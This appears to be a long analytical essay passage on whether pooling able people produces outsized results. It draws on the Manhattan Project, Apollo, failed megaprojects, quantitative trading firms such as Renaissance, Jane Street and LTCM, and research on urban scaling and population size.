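If all 409,000 people who worked for NASA and its contractors had needed to talk to one another, they would have formed about 84 billion pairs. NASA avoided this with *systems management*, which it took largely from the Air Force's missile programmes. Engineers wrote down exactly how each part had to fit its neighbours, so the people building one part could work without knowing much about the rest. Nobody could change an agreed design until engineers responsible for the connected parts had checked the effects. Stephen Johnson argues in *The Secret of Apollo* (2002) that these procedures, more than any single invention, made such complicated machines reliable. They also required a great deal of paperwork and made changes slower.

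The procedures also failed when the assumptions behind them were wrong. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin was full of pure oxygen and flammable material, but NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel. Nearly 21 months passed before the next crew flew.

NASA saved time by changing how it tested rockets. Engineers normally flew a new rocket's first stage with dummy stages on top, then added the real ones over several flights. In 1963 George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, ordered *all-up testing*, in which the first flight would use all the real stages. This removed several steps that had to be done in sequence. The Saturn V worked on its first flight in November 1967. On the second, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart. NASA found the causes and put three astronauts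 on the third, which took them around the Moon in December 1968.

All-up testing risks losing the whole rocket to one bad part, and NASA reduced that risk by firing each stage on the ground first. The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, also flew complete from the start, but its builders never fired the 30-engine first stage as a unit on the ground. All four of its launches, between 1969 and 1972, failed. The Soviet effort had also started later, had less money and was split between rival design bureaus, so the lack of a full ground test is only part of the explanation.

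Generous early funding helped Apollo as well. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* argues that most later NASA programmes missed their schedules because they lacked it. The first landing of Artemis, the current American Moon programme, is planned for 2028, more than ten years after the programme began. Dreier expects Artemis to have spent about $105 billion by that landing.

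### Four bomb programmes compared

By 1940, scientists in several countries saw that a uranium bomb might be possible. The efforts that followed give some idea of how much talent, money and stolen knowledge each mattered.

| Country | Full commitment to a bomb | First test | Main help from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | July 1945 | British calculations and scientists |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | August 1949 | Designs obtained by spies |
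| Britain | 1947 | October 1952 | Experience at Los Alamos |
| Germany | Never | Never | None |

Britain had the talent first. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists working there, calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium-235 than people had thought. Their figure was too low, and Wellerstein notes that German estimates were more accurate. But the calculation convinced a British committee, which then helped convince the Americans. Britain lacked the resources to build the factories while fighting for survival, so it sent its scientists to join the American project.

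Scientists in Germany had discovered fission, and the country still had excellent physicists, although many others had fled. In early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb was possible but would come too late to affect the war. Germany spent roughly 8 million reichsmarks on nuclear research, about a thousandth of what the Americans spent. Wellerstein regards this limited effort as the result of a judgement about risk and resources, not a scientific failure. He thinks the American decision to go ahead was more surprising. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took the question directly to Roosevelt, and Wellerstein suspects that a wider review would have delayed the project or stopped it.

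The Soviet programme was small until the bombing of Hiroshima, when Stalin gave it overriding priority. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it. David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved one or two years. But the spies mostly supplied the results of design work, which had taken a small part of the American budget. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build its own reactors, and Wellerstein cites estimates that this took about 600,000 people, some of them prisoners.

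Money and priority seem to have decided which country got the bomb first. But all four countries had physicists who understood the problem, so the comparison can't show how a country without such physicists would have done.

### What von Neumann could and could not speed up

Grace uses the Manhattan Project to argue against expecting too much from a single superhuman mind. The project took a hundred thousand people several years, and von Neumann's joining did not reduce it to an afternoon's work. Grace concludes that we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than one person to produce better weapons than a group of that size, and that people who do expect this are wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

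That factor is too large as a comparison of thinking, because most of the hundred thousand people were building and running factories. The budget gives a better idea of the limit. If von Neumann had done all the work of Los Alamos and the other research laboratories instantly and for free, the project would have cost about 8% less. The reactors would still have needed months to make enough plutonium.

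Von Neumann made a difference to one part of the problem. The plutonium bomb worked by *implosion*, in which explosives squeeze a ball of metal from all sides. Visiting Los Alamos in 1943, he argued that a faster implosion would compress the metal, so a bomb would need less of it, and he later helped design the shaped charges. Turning the design into a weapon then took other people many months and more than 20,000 usable explosive castings.

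The 8% figure leaves out ideas that change what the factories have to do. The best example is the centrifuge, which the Americans abandoned in 1942. After the war, German and Austrian engineers held prisoner in the Soviet Union solved its mechanical problems. Gaseous diffusion, one of the methods used at Oak Ridge, needed roughly fifty times as much electricity as modern centrifuges do. Solving those problems in 1942 might have made much of Oak Ridge unnecessary.

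John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, argued that Apollo should use a small lander that would separate from the main craft in lunar orbit, making the mission much lighter. Senior colleagues dismissed the idea as dangerous. He bypassed them and wrote to one of NASA's top officials in 1961, and NASA adopted the plan the next year. An exceptional individual can thus be worth thousands of others, but only if a better plan exists and the organization will listen. Grace grants that certain people may have kept the Manhattan Project from taking twice as many person-years, and thinks they were more likely to be managers than scientists.

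### How much power the projects brought

The atomic bomb came closer than almost any other invention to giving one country a decisive strategic advantage, but the American monopoly lasted only four years. During those years the Soviet Union backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The bomb may have discouraged Stalin from going further, but nobody knows whether he wanted to.

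American restraint was only one reason the atomic monopoly did not lead to dominance. The United States had about 9 bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of senior American officers studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs and estimated that it would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity but would not by itself make the country surrender. Wellerstein adds that American officials wrongly believed a single atomic "secret" would protect the monopoly for a long time, and that they let the wartime plants decline. A more ruthless government would have built bombs faster, but it would still have had only a few years to use them before the Soviet Union caught up.

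The United States won the race to the Moon outright, but Apollo changed the balance of power much less than the Manhattan Project did. It brought prestige and showed what American industry could do, but both superpowers already had missiles that could reach each other's cities.

### Concentrated efforts that missed their aims

These projects would be cited less often if they had failed. In January 1971 President Richard Nixon asked for an effort against cancer like those that had split the atom and reached the Moon, and that December Congress authorized about $1.6 billion over three years. Some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. Wellerstein suggests that it may be unfair to call the campaign a failure, since doctors can now treat many more cancers,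 but it did not do what its supporters had promised.

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, aimed to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. The project spent more than $400 million and produced working machines with many processors, but few companies wanted them because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap. Its central laboratory had only about a hundred researchers, so it is better evidence about choosing the wrong approach than about the drawbacks of size.

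After the oil crisis of 1973, the American government spent an average of $7 billion a year on energy research from 1975 to 1980, in 2008 dollars. This matched Apollo's annual average, though it was a much smaller share of the economy. The Congressional Research Service says that most observers consider the energy research less successful. The agency attributes this to conflicting aims, because the new technologies had to diversify energy supplies, make a profit and protect the environment.

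Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher, has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that 8.5% met their targets for both cost and time, and that 0.5% also delivered the expected benefits. The Manhattan Project would have failed on cost and time. Average overruns ranged from 1% for solar power to 73% for information technology and 120% for nuclear power stations. Flyvbjerg argues that solar projects do well because they consist of many identical panels, so builders improve with practice and one bad panel does little harm. These figures measure performance against forecasts, which promoters often make too optimistic to win approval, so they aren't evidence that large teams get less done than small ones would have.

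The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a clear test of success, since nobody could dispute whether the bomb exploded or the astronauts came home. The basic science was also known, although the engineering was not. In late 1942 the chemical company DuPont thought it unlikely that anyone could mass-produce plutonium by 1945, but physicists could at least calculate what a reactor should do. Nobody in 1971 could make a comparable calculation for a cancer cure. The Human Genome Project, which Wellerstein mentions as a possible better model, also had a clear goal and a known method, and it finished in 2003, two years early. A clear goal and known science aren't enough on their own, since the builders of the N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, had both and still failed.

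An American executive order of November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research by giving scientists AI systems trained on federal data, and called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the order calls for the Energy Department to list at least 20 challenges in fields from biotechnology to nuclear fusion, so its aims look more like those of the 1970s energy programmes than the Manhattan Project's single aim of building a bomb.

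## Concentrated quantitative talent in financial markets

If pooling able minds ever leads to runaway success, finance is a likely place to see it. Trading firms hire mathematicians, physicists and programmers, pay them very well, and find out every day how much money their ideas made. They can then reinvest the profits in the next idea. A trader with a better forecast of next week's prices can profit from it next week, while a carmaker may take years to turn good thinking into sales. Trading firms also need far fewer people and far less equipment than a bomb programme.

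### The Medallion fund

Medallion belongs to Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician and former code-breaker Jim Simons founded in 1982. The firm has roughly 300 employees, about a third with PhDs. From 1988 to 2018 the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees and never had a losing year, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, a blog post on an analysis by the finance professor Bradford Cornell, gives 39.2% a year after fees, compared with about 10% for the stock market. If each year were a coin toss, the chance of 31 winning years in a row would be about one in two billion, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

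These figures come from Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), a journalist's book about Renaissance, a secretive firm that does not publish Medallion's accounts. A US Senate investigation provides some independent support for the scale of the profits. It estimated in 2014 that Renaissance had avoided more than $6 billion in tax by trading through a particular kind of option.

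Medallion's advantage on any one trade seems tiny. Zuckerman reports that Robert Mercer, who later helped run the firm, told a friend that the fund was right 50.75% of the time. If each trade won or lost $100, the average gain at those odds would be $1.50, and a million independent trades would bring in $1.5 million, give or take about $100,000. But buying a share tends to push up its price. If the fund's own orders made each trade $1.50 more expensive, the profit would disappear.

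That is the usual explanation for why Renaissance keeps Medallion small. The firm stopped accepting new outside investors in 1993, had bought out nearly all existing ones by 2005, and pays out most of the profits each year, which has kept the fund at around $10 billion or less. Reinvesting everything was never realistic, because at 39% a year, $10 billion would grow to about $195 trillion in 30 years, more than the world's annual output. The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry*, a 2019 review of Zuckerman's book, puts Medallion's total trading profits since 1988 at $100 billion. These profits made Simons and many colleagues extremely rich but did not bring them close to controlling the financial system.

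Renaissance also runs much larger funds for outsiders, which have had lower returns. In 2016 Medallion gained 25% after fees, while the Institutional Equities fund gained 21.5% and the Institutional Diversified Alpha fund 10.7%, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). The gap is often wider. Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* reports a difference of 17 to 19 percentage points by mid-April of one year, and quotes Cornell calling the outside funds' returns "relatively mundane". In 2020 Medallion gained about 76% after fees, while the outside funds lost between a fifth and a third.

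The same firm, with access to the same talent, therefore does much worse with more money. The comparison is imperfect because the outside funds hold shares for longer and depend more on the general direction of the market, and because employees have an obvious reason to keep the best ideas for the fund they own.

### The largest trading firms

Jane Street has found a way to employ more people profitably. It is mainly a *market maker*, a firm that continually offers to buy and sell, and earns the small difference between the two prices. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) reports that the firm, with 3,500 employees, had trading revenue of $39.6 billion in 2025, 11% more than the bank JPMorgan Chase. The firm paid its staff an average of $2.68 million each, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street's Pay Pool More Than Doubled to $9.4 Billion in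 2025* (2026).

Jane Street's revenue per employee was about $11.3 million, 33 times Walmart's. This overstates the difference between them, because trading revenue is counted after subtracting the cost of the securities Jane Street buys and resells, whereas Walmart's revenue includes the full price of its groceries. Part of Jane Street's $39.6 billion in revenue came from the rising value of its stakes in private companies, including the AI developer Anthropic. Its revenue was only about half as much in 2024, when its staff was not much smaller, so growth in headcount evidently explains little of the increase.

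Jane Street's rivals are also prospering. Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading each took in a little over $12 billion in 2025 (Hedgeweek, *Jane Street outpaces rivals with record $40bn trading haul*). Hudson River nearly matched that in a single quarter of 2026, with revenue of $11.4 billion and a net profit of $7.4 billion (Hedgeweek, *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*). The London firm Quadrature made $8.7 billion in trading profits in a year (Hedgeweek, *London quant fund Quadrature generates $8.7bn in trading profits*). If ability compounded without limit, one of these firms should by now have driven out the others.

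Some of their success also depends on the kind of trading they do. Davies (2026), in *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026*, notes that market makers and quantitative hedge funds recruit from the same pool of mathematics, physics and computer science PhDs. In 2026 the hedge funds did very badly, while the market makers did very well because prices jumped around without going far in either direction.

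### Why prices leave something to find

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that market prices cannot fully reflect all available information if information is costly, although economists had tended to assume that they do. If prices already reflected everything, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any. Prices would then reflect no information, and research would be very profitable.

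In their model, traders either pay c to research a share or infer what they can from its price. The price is an imperfect guide because some people buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. More traders do research until it is no more attractive than relying on the price, which happens when

e^(rc) = √(V_price/V_research)

Here r is the traders' dislike of risk, V_price is the variance of the share's eventual payoff for somebody who knows only the price, and V_research is the variance for somebody who has done the research. If rc is 0.1, people who rely on the price face 22% more variance than researchers. Halving the cost of research reduces the difference to about 11%.

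Cheaper research makes prices more accurate and leaves less for the next researcher to gain. In the model, everyone can buy the same research at the same cost, so nobody does better than anyone else after paying for it. A firm like Renaissance can do better only by finding things that others miss or by finding the same things at a lower cost.

### How new money uses up a manager's skill

Jonathan Berk and Richard Green asked in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004) why investors in mutual funds rarely beat the market if some fund managers are skilled. They answered that investors notice skill and send money to the managers who have it until the extra return is gone.

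In a simple version of the model, a manager can beat the market by α before costs. Trading costs, as a share of the fund, rise with its size q as aq, and the manager charges a fee of f. Investors' return above the market is then

α − aq − f

Money flows in as long as this is positive and stops when q = (α − f)/a.

Suppose a manager's α is 6%, each extra $1 billion adds 1 percentage point to costs, and the fee is 2%. With a $1 billion fund, investors beat the market by 3% and the manager earns $20 million. The good results attract money until the fund reaches $4 billion. Costs are now 4%, so investors only match the market, but the manager earns $80 million. A manager with an α of 10% would end up with $8 billion and earn $160 million, and her investors would also only match the market. Neither manager would appear to have any skill if judged by their investors' returns.

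In the working-paper version, Berk and Green (2002) fitted the model to data on how money moves between funds and which funds survive. They found the data consistent with 80% of active managers having at least enough skill to make back their fees. That estimate depends on the model, and Farnsworth (2025) argues in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* that the model is wrong about what happens when gains or losses move a fund away from its best size. Investors are also not always as alert as the model assumes. Berk and Tonks (2007) found in *Return Persistence and Fund Flows in the Worst Performing Mutual Funds* that the worst funds often keep doing badly because their remaining investors fail to withdraw their money.

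Medallion's owners refused the money that would have let the fund grow until its returns were ordinary, as happens in the model. They are both the managers and the investors, so they would gain nothing from that growth.

### Tests of fund size and industry size

It is hard to test whether growth harms a fund's returns. Better managers attract more money, so comparing large funds with small ones can hide the harm. Following one fund over time can exaggerate it, because a lucky run makes the fund bigger just before its performance falls back to normal.

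Ľuboš Pástor, Robert Stambaugh and Lucian Taylor tried to correct for both problems in *Scale and Skill in Active Management* (2015), using data on more than 3,000 American share funds from 1979 to 2011. Their estimates suggested that a fund does worse as it grows, but were too imprecise to rule out no effect. They found much stronger evidence that funds do worse as the whole industry grows. Managers seemed to become more skilled over the period, but their results did not improve because they were competing with more money and more skilled rivals.

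Later researchers disagree about whether growth lowers an individual fund's returns. Min Zhu (2018) refined the method and found clear evidence that it does. Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz compared funds just above and just below the cut-offs for Morningstar's star ratings. An extra star brings in a lot of money without any change in skill, and they found that this money did little harm to later returns. If they are right, Berk and Green's mechanism is too weak to explain why so few funds beat the market.

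In an older study, Joseph Chen and colleagues (2004) examined more directly whether large funds do worse because of the amount of money they manage or the way they are organized. They found that large funds did worse mainly when they invested in small companies, whose shares are hard to trade in quantity. Belonging to a large family of funds didn't hurt a fund's returns. A big investment company can therefore employ hundreds of analysts without hurting its results if it divides the money among many funds. But they also found signs that organization matters, since funds with a single manager did better than team-run funds at investing in small local companies, where much of the useful knowledge is hard to put in a report.

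### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had as impressive a staff as any fund in history. John Meriwether, a celebrated bond trader, founded it in 1994, and his partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing options. After fees, it gained 43% in 1995 and 41% in 1996.

Many of LTCM's trades were bets that the prices of two similar assets would converge. A newly issued American government bond, for example, often costs slightly more than a nearly identical one issued six months earlier, because it is easier to resell. LTCM would buy the older bond, bet against the newer one and wait. The gain on each dollar was very small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile.

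Other firms learned to make the same trades, the price gaps narrowed, and LTCM's return fell to 17% in 1997. At the end of that year it gave $2.7 billion back to its investors, much as Renaissance did, but it did not shrink its positions to match. It began 1998 with about $4.7 billion of capital and about $125 billion of borrowed money, so a 1% fall in the value of its assets would cost it more than a quarter of its capital.

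In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and investors sold risky assets and bought safer ones, which widened the gaps that LTCM expected to close. On 21 August the fund lost about $550 million, roughly twelve times the typical daily movement in its models. It lost 44% of its capital that month and about $4.6 billion in all. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the fund's main lenders, and 14 banks put in $3.6 billion to prevent a sudden collapse.

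The partners had spread their money over many markets, which works only while the bets are independent. The formula for effective team size also applies to trades. A hundred trades with a correlation of 0.02 spread risk about as well as 34 independent ones. If a crisis raises the correlation to 0.5, they spread it only about as well as two, and the fund's value swings four times as widely. In 1998 the correlation rose partly because LTCM's imitators held the same positions and had to sell them at the same time. The partners may even have been right about where prices would end up, since the banks wound up the fund by early 2000 and made a small profit, but they couldn't wait because their lenders wanted their money in September 1998.

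A similar episode occurred in AI stocks in July 2026. The hedge fund Situational Awareness, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, lost 67% and had to sell most of its listed shares to Citadel to satisfy its lenders, according to Hedgeweek (2026). 金融界's *史上最大交易亏损榜刷新* (2026) ranks the fund's $35 billion loss first among the largest trading losses and lists LTCM's as $9.5 billion, apparently in today's money.

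Jane Street had a stake in Situational Awareness and lost about $15 billion in July, its first monthly loss in about a decade. It had bought options that pay out when markets fall. Hedgeweek's *AI sell-off and Situational Awareness exposures sees Jane Street take $15bn July* explains that these options suit a sudden crash and gave poor protection against a decline that lasted all month. Unlike LTCM, Jane Street could absorb the loss. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that the firm had still taken in more than $40 billion since January and that investors bought $14.6 billion of its bonds in August.

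### Market depth and competitors' learning

These limits have causes other than poor teamwork. The first is *market depth*, the amount a trader can buy or sell without moving the price much. Even if all 300 people at Renaissance shared every thought instantly, Medallion's orders would still push prices against the fund.

Market depth limits the use of money more than the use of intelligence. In the simple version of Berk and Green's model, a manager who chooses her own fee earns the most by setting it at α/2, which gives her an income of α²/4a. In the earlier example, her income is $90 million at an α of 6% and $360 million at 12%. Doubling her skill would quadruple her income, even though she couldn't put another billion dollars to good use at either skill level.

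The second limit is that competitors learn, which reduces α itself. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) studied 97 patterns that academics had reported as predicting share returns. In the years between the end of each study's data and its publication, before most traders could have read about the pattern, the profit from trading on these patterns was 26% lower than in the original studies. After publication, it was 58% lower. The first fall probably happened because the patterns were partly luck, and most of the rest because traders read the research and used it.

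Competitors also learn to act faster. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015) studied brief gaps between the prices of two investments that track the S&P 500 share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. Firms had spent heavily on faster connections to compete for roughly the same profits. A firm that stopped investing would have lost its share to faster rivals.

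Traders who beat the market profit from other people's mistakes about prices, and their own trading corrects those mistakes, which limits how much money a fund like Medallion can invest profitably. Medallion's success is good evidence that a few hundred able people can outthink a very large market for decades, but its small size is weak evidence of how much they would achieve at other work, which may not have the same limit. For example, a better battery design does not become less useful as more of the batteries are made.

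## Innovation at the scale of cities and whole populations

Cities offer the best-known evidence that adding people can make each person more productive. People in big cities earn and patent more than people in small towns, although nobody manages a city's work as a whole.

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, fitted the power law Y = aN^β to cities in the United States, Europe and China, where N is a city's population and Y is the quantity being measured. They defined American cities by commuting, so each includes the suburbs whose residents work there. The table gives some of their values of β.

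| Quantity | Cities | β |
|---|---|---|
| New patents | 331 American | 1.27 |
| Inventors | 331 American | 1.25 |
| Serious crimes | 287 American | 1.16 |
| Economic output | 295 Chinese | 1.15 |
| Total wages | 361 American | 1.12 |
| Housing | 316 American | 1.00 |
| Road surface | 29 German | 0.83 |
| Petrol stations | 318 American | 0.77 |

Wages and patents rise faster than a city's population, while roads and petrol stations rise more slowly because more people share each one. *Urban Scaling and Effects of Municipal Boundaries* (2022) gives an exponent of about 1.15 for the output of Dutch cities. At that exponent, a city twice as large as another produces about 2.2 times as much (2^1.15), or about 11% more per head (2^0.15 ≈ 1.11). Writers often say 15%, which mistakes the exponent for a percentage. A city 100 times as large produces about twice as much per head.

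A city twice the size of another has, on average, about 21% more patents per resident and 19% more inventors per resident. Big cities therefore patent more per resident mainly because a larger share of their residents are inventors, and the average inventor there produces hardly any more patents than one in a smaller city.

Cities can have an exponent above 1, and so increasing returns, without any of them becoming dominant. Bettencourt and colleagues calculated that if a city could keep turning such gains into more residents, its population would become infinite in a finite time. But they also found that housing costs rise with city size about as fast as incomes do. Someone who moves to a bigger city for an 11% raise may spend all of it on rent, and then has no reason to move. Firms with increasing returns are more likely to become dominant, because their owners can reinvest the surplus.

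### Deriving the exponent from contacts and travel costs

In *The Origins of Scaling in Cities* (Bettencourt, 2013), the exponents follow from two ideas. People produce more when they meet more people, and a city cannot spread so far that its residents can't afford to cross it. The simplest version has four steps:

1. The number of people a resident meets is proportional to the city's density, N/A, where A is its land area. If contacts are worth the same on average everywhere, output per head is GN/A and total output is GN²/A, where G is a constant.
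2. Crossing the city costs each resident an amount proportional to its width, c√A.
3. The city spreads until residents can only just afford this, so GN/A = c√A. Solving for A shows that land area grows as N^(2/3).
4. Putting that area into GN²/A gives a total output that grows as N^(4/3).

An exponent of 1.33 is higher than nearly all the measured ones. Bettencourt's fuller version accounts for people meeting along streets rather than all over the city's land. Each new resident needs roughly enough street to reach the nearest neighbour, a distance proportional to √(A/N). Total street area then grows as N√(A/N), or N^(5/6). Replacing land area with street area in the output formula gives N^(2 − 5/6), or N^(7/6).

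The predicted exponents are therefore 0.83 for roads and 1.17 for output. American data for 2006 gave close values of 0.85 and 1.13, but the margin of error for output (1.10 to 1.15) excludes 1.17. The theory has an adjustable parameter for how thoroughly people explore their city, and a lower value would reduce the predicted output exponent to 1.13, so a rough match is weak support. Measuring contacts would be a more direct test, but the exponents Bettencourt reports for contacts per person range from 0 to 0.25, against a prediction of 0.17.

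### Disputes over the exponents

Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, argued that the close fit of these power laws is largely an artifact of using city totals, which are bound to be higher where there are more people. Across 366 American cities, population explains 96% of the variation in total output, but Shalizi calculated that it would explain 94% even if output per head had nothing to do with city size. It explains only 24% of the variation in output per head. A curve on which the gains eventually level off fits about as well as a power law, so the data cannot show that the gains continue in ever larger cities.

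Shalizi also found that city size made no difference to output per head after adjusting for the shares of four industries: information technology, finance, professional services and company management. Such industries gather in big cities because specialists need many customers. A heart surgeon in a big city, for example, also treats patients from the surrounding towns, so part of the city's high output depends on those towns staying small. But specialization is also one way that size could make people more productive, as in Becker and Murphy's theory, so adjusting for industry may remove some of the real effect of size. Only 133 cities had complete data for this test.

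The results also depend on where researchers draw a city's boundary. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) combined 8,850 small districts of England and Wales into cities in more than 20,000 ways. They varied the density and the share of commuters that a district needed to count as part of a city. Total income rose in proportion to population under all these definitions. Patents rose faster than population among cities of at least 10,000 people, but among cities of at least 50,000 they may have risen only in proportion to it. The places with the most patents for their size included Cambridge, which is much smaller than Manchester or Birmingham.

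Another weakness of the usual statistical method is that it gives a village as much weight as a metropolis. In Brazil, half the population lives in 3.6% of the municipalities, so the other 96.4% largely determine the exponent. Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, applied five statistical models to 15 datasets. They judged that four quantities rose faster than population, three rose more slowly, four rose in proportion, and four were unclear. Economic output rose faster than population in the United States, Brazil and a group of rich countries, the only three places where they measured it. Patents rose only in proportion to population in both patent datasets. The evidence for increasing returns is therefore better for output than for invention, and British cities may be an exception even for output.

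All of these studies compare different cities at one time, which may not show what happens when a city grows. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, followed wages in 363 American cities from 1969 to 2015. The exponent across cities stayed close to 1.13, but the average exponent within a city was between 4 and 5. City growth can't have an effect that large. Wages rose across the country for many other reasons while most cities grew slowly, and a simple fit wrongly includes all of that increase in the effect of population. According to *On the relation between Transversal and Longitudinal Scaling in Cities* (2019), the average exponent within Brazilian cities is near the exponent across them once such outside trends are removed, though individual cities differ a lot.

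Keuschnigg (2019), in *Scaling trajectories of cities*, followed 73 Swedish labour markets from 1990 to 2012. After adjusting for education, experience and national growth, he found that average wages rose with an exponent of 0.094 as a labour market grew, or about 7% per doubling in size, compared with 0.039, or about 3% per doubling, across labour markets in 2012. But the number of men in his sample grew 2.45-fold while Sweden's population grew by about a tenth, so the way he built the sample probably accounts for much of the measured growth.

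### Do cities make people more productive or attract productive people?

Big cities could also have higher wages because able people move there. Keuschnigg, Mutgan and Hedström (2019), in *Urban scaling and the regional divide*, tested this with records of 1.29 million Swedish men, including their scores on the army's ability tests for conscripts. Men in the four largest labour markets scored half a standard deviation higher than men elsewhere. Total wages rose with the size of the labour market with an exponent of 1.082, which is 0.082 above proportional growth. The estimated part of this excess due to city life itself was 0.028 (34%) when comparing men with similar education, experience, ability and types of job, and 0.050 (61%) when tracking the wages of men who moved to larger labour markets. So roughly half the advantage came from the city and the rest from who lived there. The most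 educated men gained the most from moving.

Inventors who move between cities should provide a similar test for innovation. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2019) used American patents from 1971 to 2007 and measured a cluster's size by the number of inventors in the same city and field. An inventor's patents per year rose with cluster size to the power of 0.066, so doubling the cluster would raise each inventor's output by about 5%. Moretti estimated that spreading inventors evenly across the country would reduce the number of patents by 11%.

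These results now look much weaker. In July 2026 the *American Economic Review*, which had published Moretti's paper, published a reanalysis by Wiebe, *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors: Comment*. Wiebe (2026) found that Moretti's test of what happens after inventors move did not use the change in cluster size caused by the move. A corrected test found no effect. A second test, meant to rule out causes such as local subsidies, had a coding error, and its result was not statistically significant once corrected. Wiebe cautions that the data may misrecord some moves, which would hide a real effect. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, he adds that after he corrected the analysis of citations, patents from larger clusters received fewer citations on average, so larger clusters may produce more patents but worse ones.

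Moretti also studied Rochester, New York, where the film company Kodak employed more than half of the city's inventors in 1996. Digital photography then destroyed Kodak's main business, and Rochester's cluster of inventors shrank by about half relative to clusters in other cities. Inventors in Rochester who had never worked for Kodak or in photography became roughly a fifth less productive than similar inventors in other cities. None of the ten problems Wiebe lists concerns this result. But Rochester is only one city, and the loss of its main employer could have hurt other firms in ways that had little to do with sharing ideas.

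### Why a city may gain where a firm does not

If cities do raise output per head, they do it without the management that causes trouble in large firms. A city has no common plan for its businesses, so orders don't have to pass through seven layers of management and lose their meaning on the way. Firms need to coordinate only when they depend on each other, and then they can sign a contract. Most of a city's work is therefore done in parallel, and people can choose which contacts are worth their time.

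People can also leave a badly run firm without leaving the city. In 1957 eight engineers left the laboratory of William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor and a notoriously difficult boss, to start Fairchild Semiconductor nearby. Two of the eight, Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel. Both times, their skills stayed in the region. Half of listed American companies disappear within about a decade, but their former staff and customers often remain in the same city.

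*Emergent Cities* (Axtell and Florida, 2006) simulates a million workers who form firms and cities. Members of a firm share its output equally, so they have less reason to work hard as it grows, and beyond a certain size the firm becomes unstable. Workers then join another firm or start one, and 99% of new firms stay in the founder's current city. The model produces realistic distributions of firm and city sizes, with firms constantly rising and falling inside cities. It does not test whether larger cities are more productive, but it shows how cities can grow large even when the size of firms is limited.

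In a city, a new idea also has many independent chances of finding a backer. In 1986, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared such arrangements with hierarchies. Suppose that any investor or executive has an 80% chance of rejecting a good idea. An inventor inside a firm with one decision-maker has a 20% chance of approval, while an inventor who can approach ten independent investors has an 89% chance that at least one will agree. More bad ideas also get money. If each investor would back a particular bad idea 5% of the time, its chance of finding support rises from 5% to 40%. Many attempts therefore work best when failures are cheap, as with software, and less well when each attempt is as expensive as a plutonium factory. Small research teams are also more likely to disrupt earlier work, which may be another reason to have many of them.

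Because of this freedom, nobody can direct a whole city toward one purpose. The New York area produces more than most countries, but its mayor could not order its bankers and engineers to spend a decade building a bomb. High returns to size therefore give a city's leaders much less power than the same returns would give the head of a firm or a state.

### Population size and the loss of skills

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that whole societies work as "collective brains". In his view, people owe most of their technology to copying and recombining what others know, so larger and better-connected populations should have more of it. In a 2004 paper he modelled this for a skill such as boat-building. Every learner tries to copy the best person in a population of N. The most common result is worse than the original by an amount c, but the results vary, and s measures how much. Average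 skill then changes in each generation by

−c + s(ln N + 0.58)

In a larger population, somebody is more likely to improve on the original by luck or insight, and everyone in the next generation can copy that person. A population needs about 600 people to maintain a skill if c is seven times s, and about 1,700 if c is eight times s. A group of 1,000 would therefore keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one, even if its members were as clever as anyone else.

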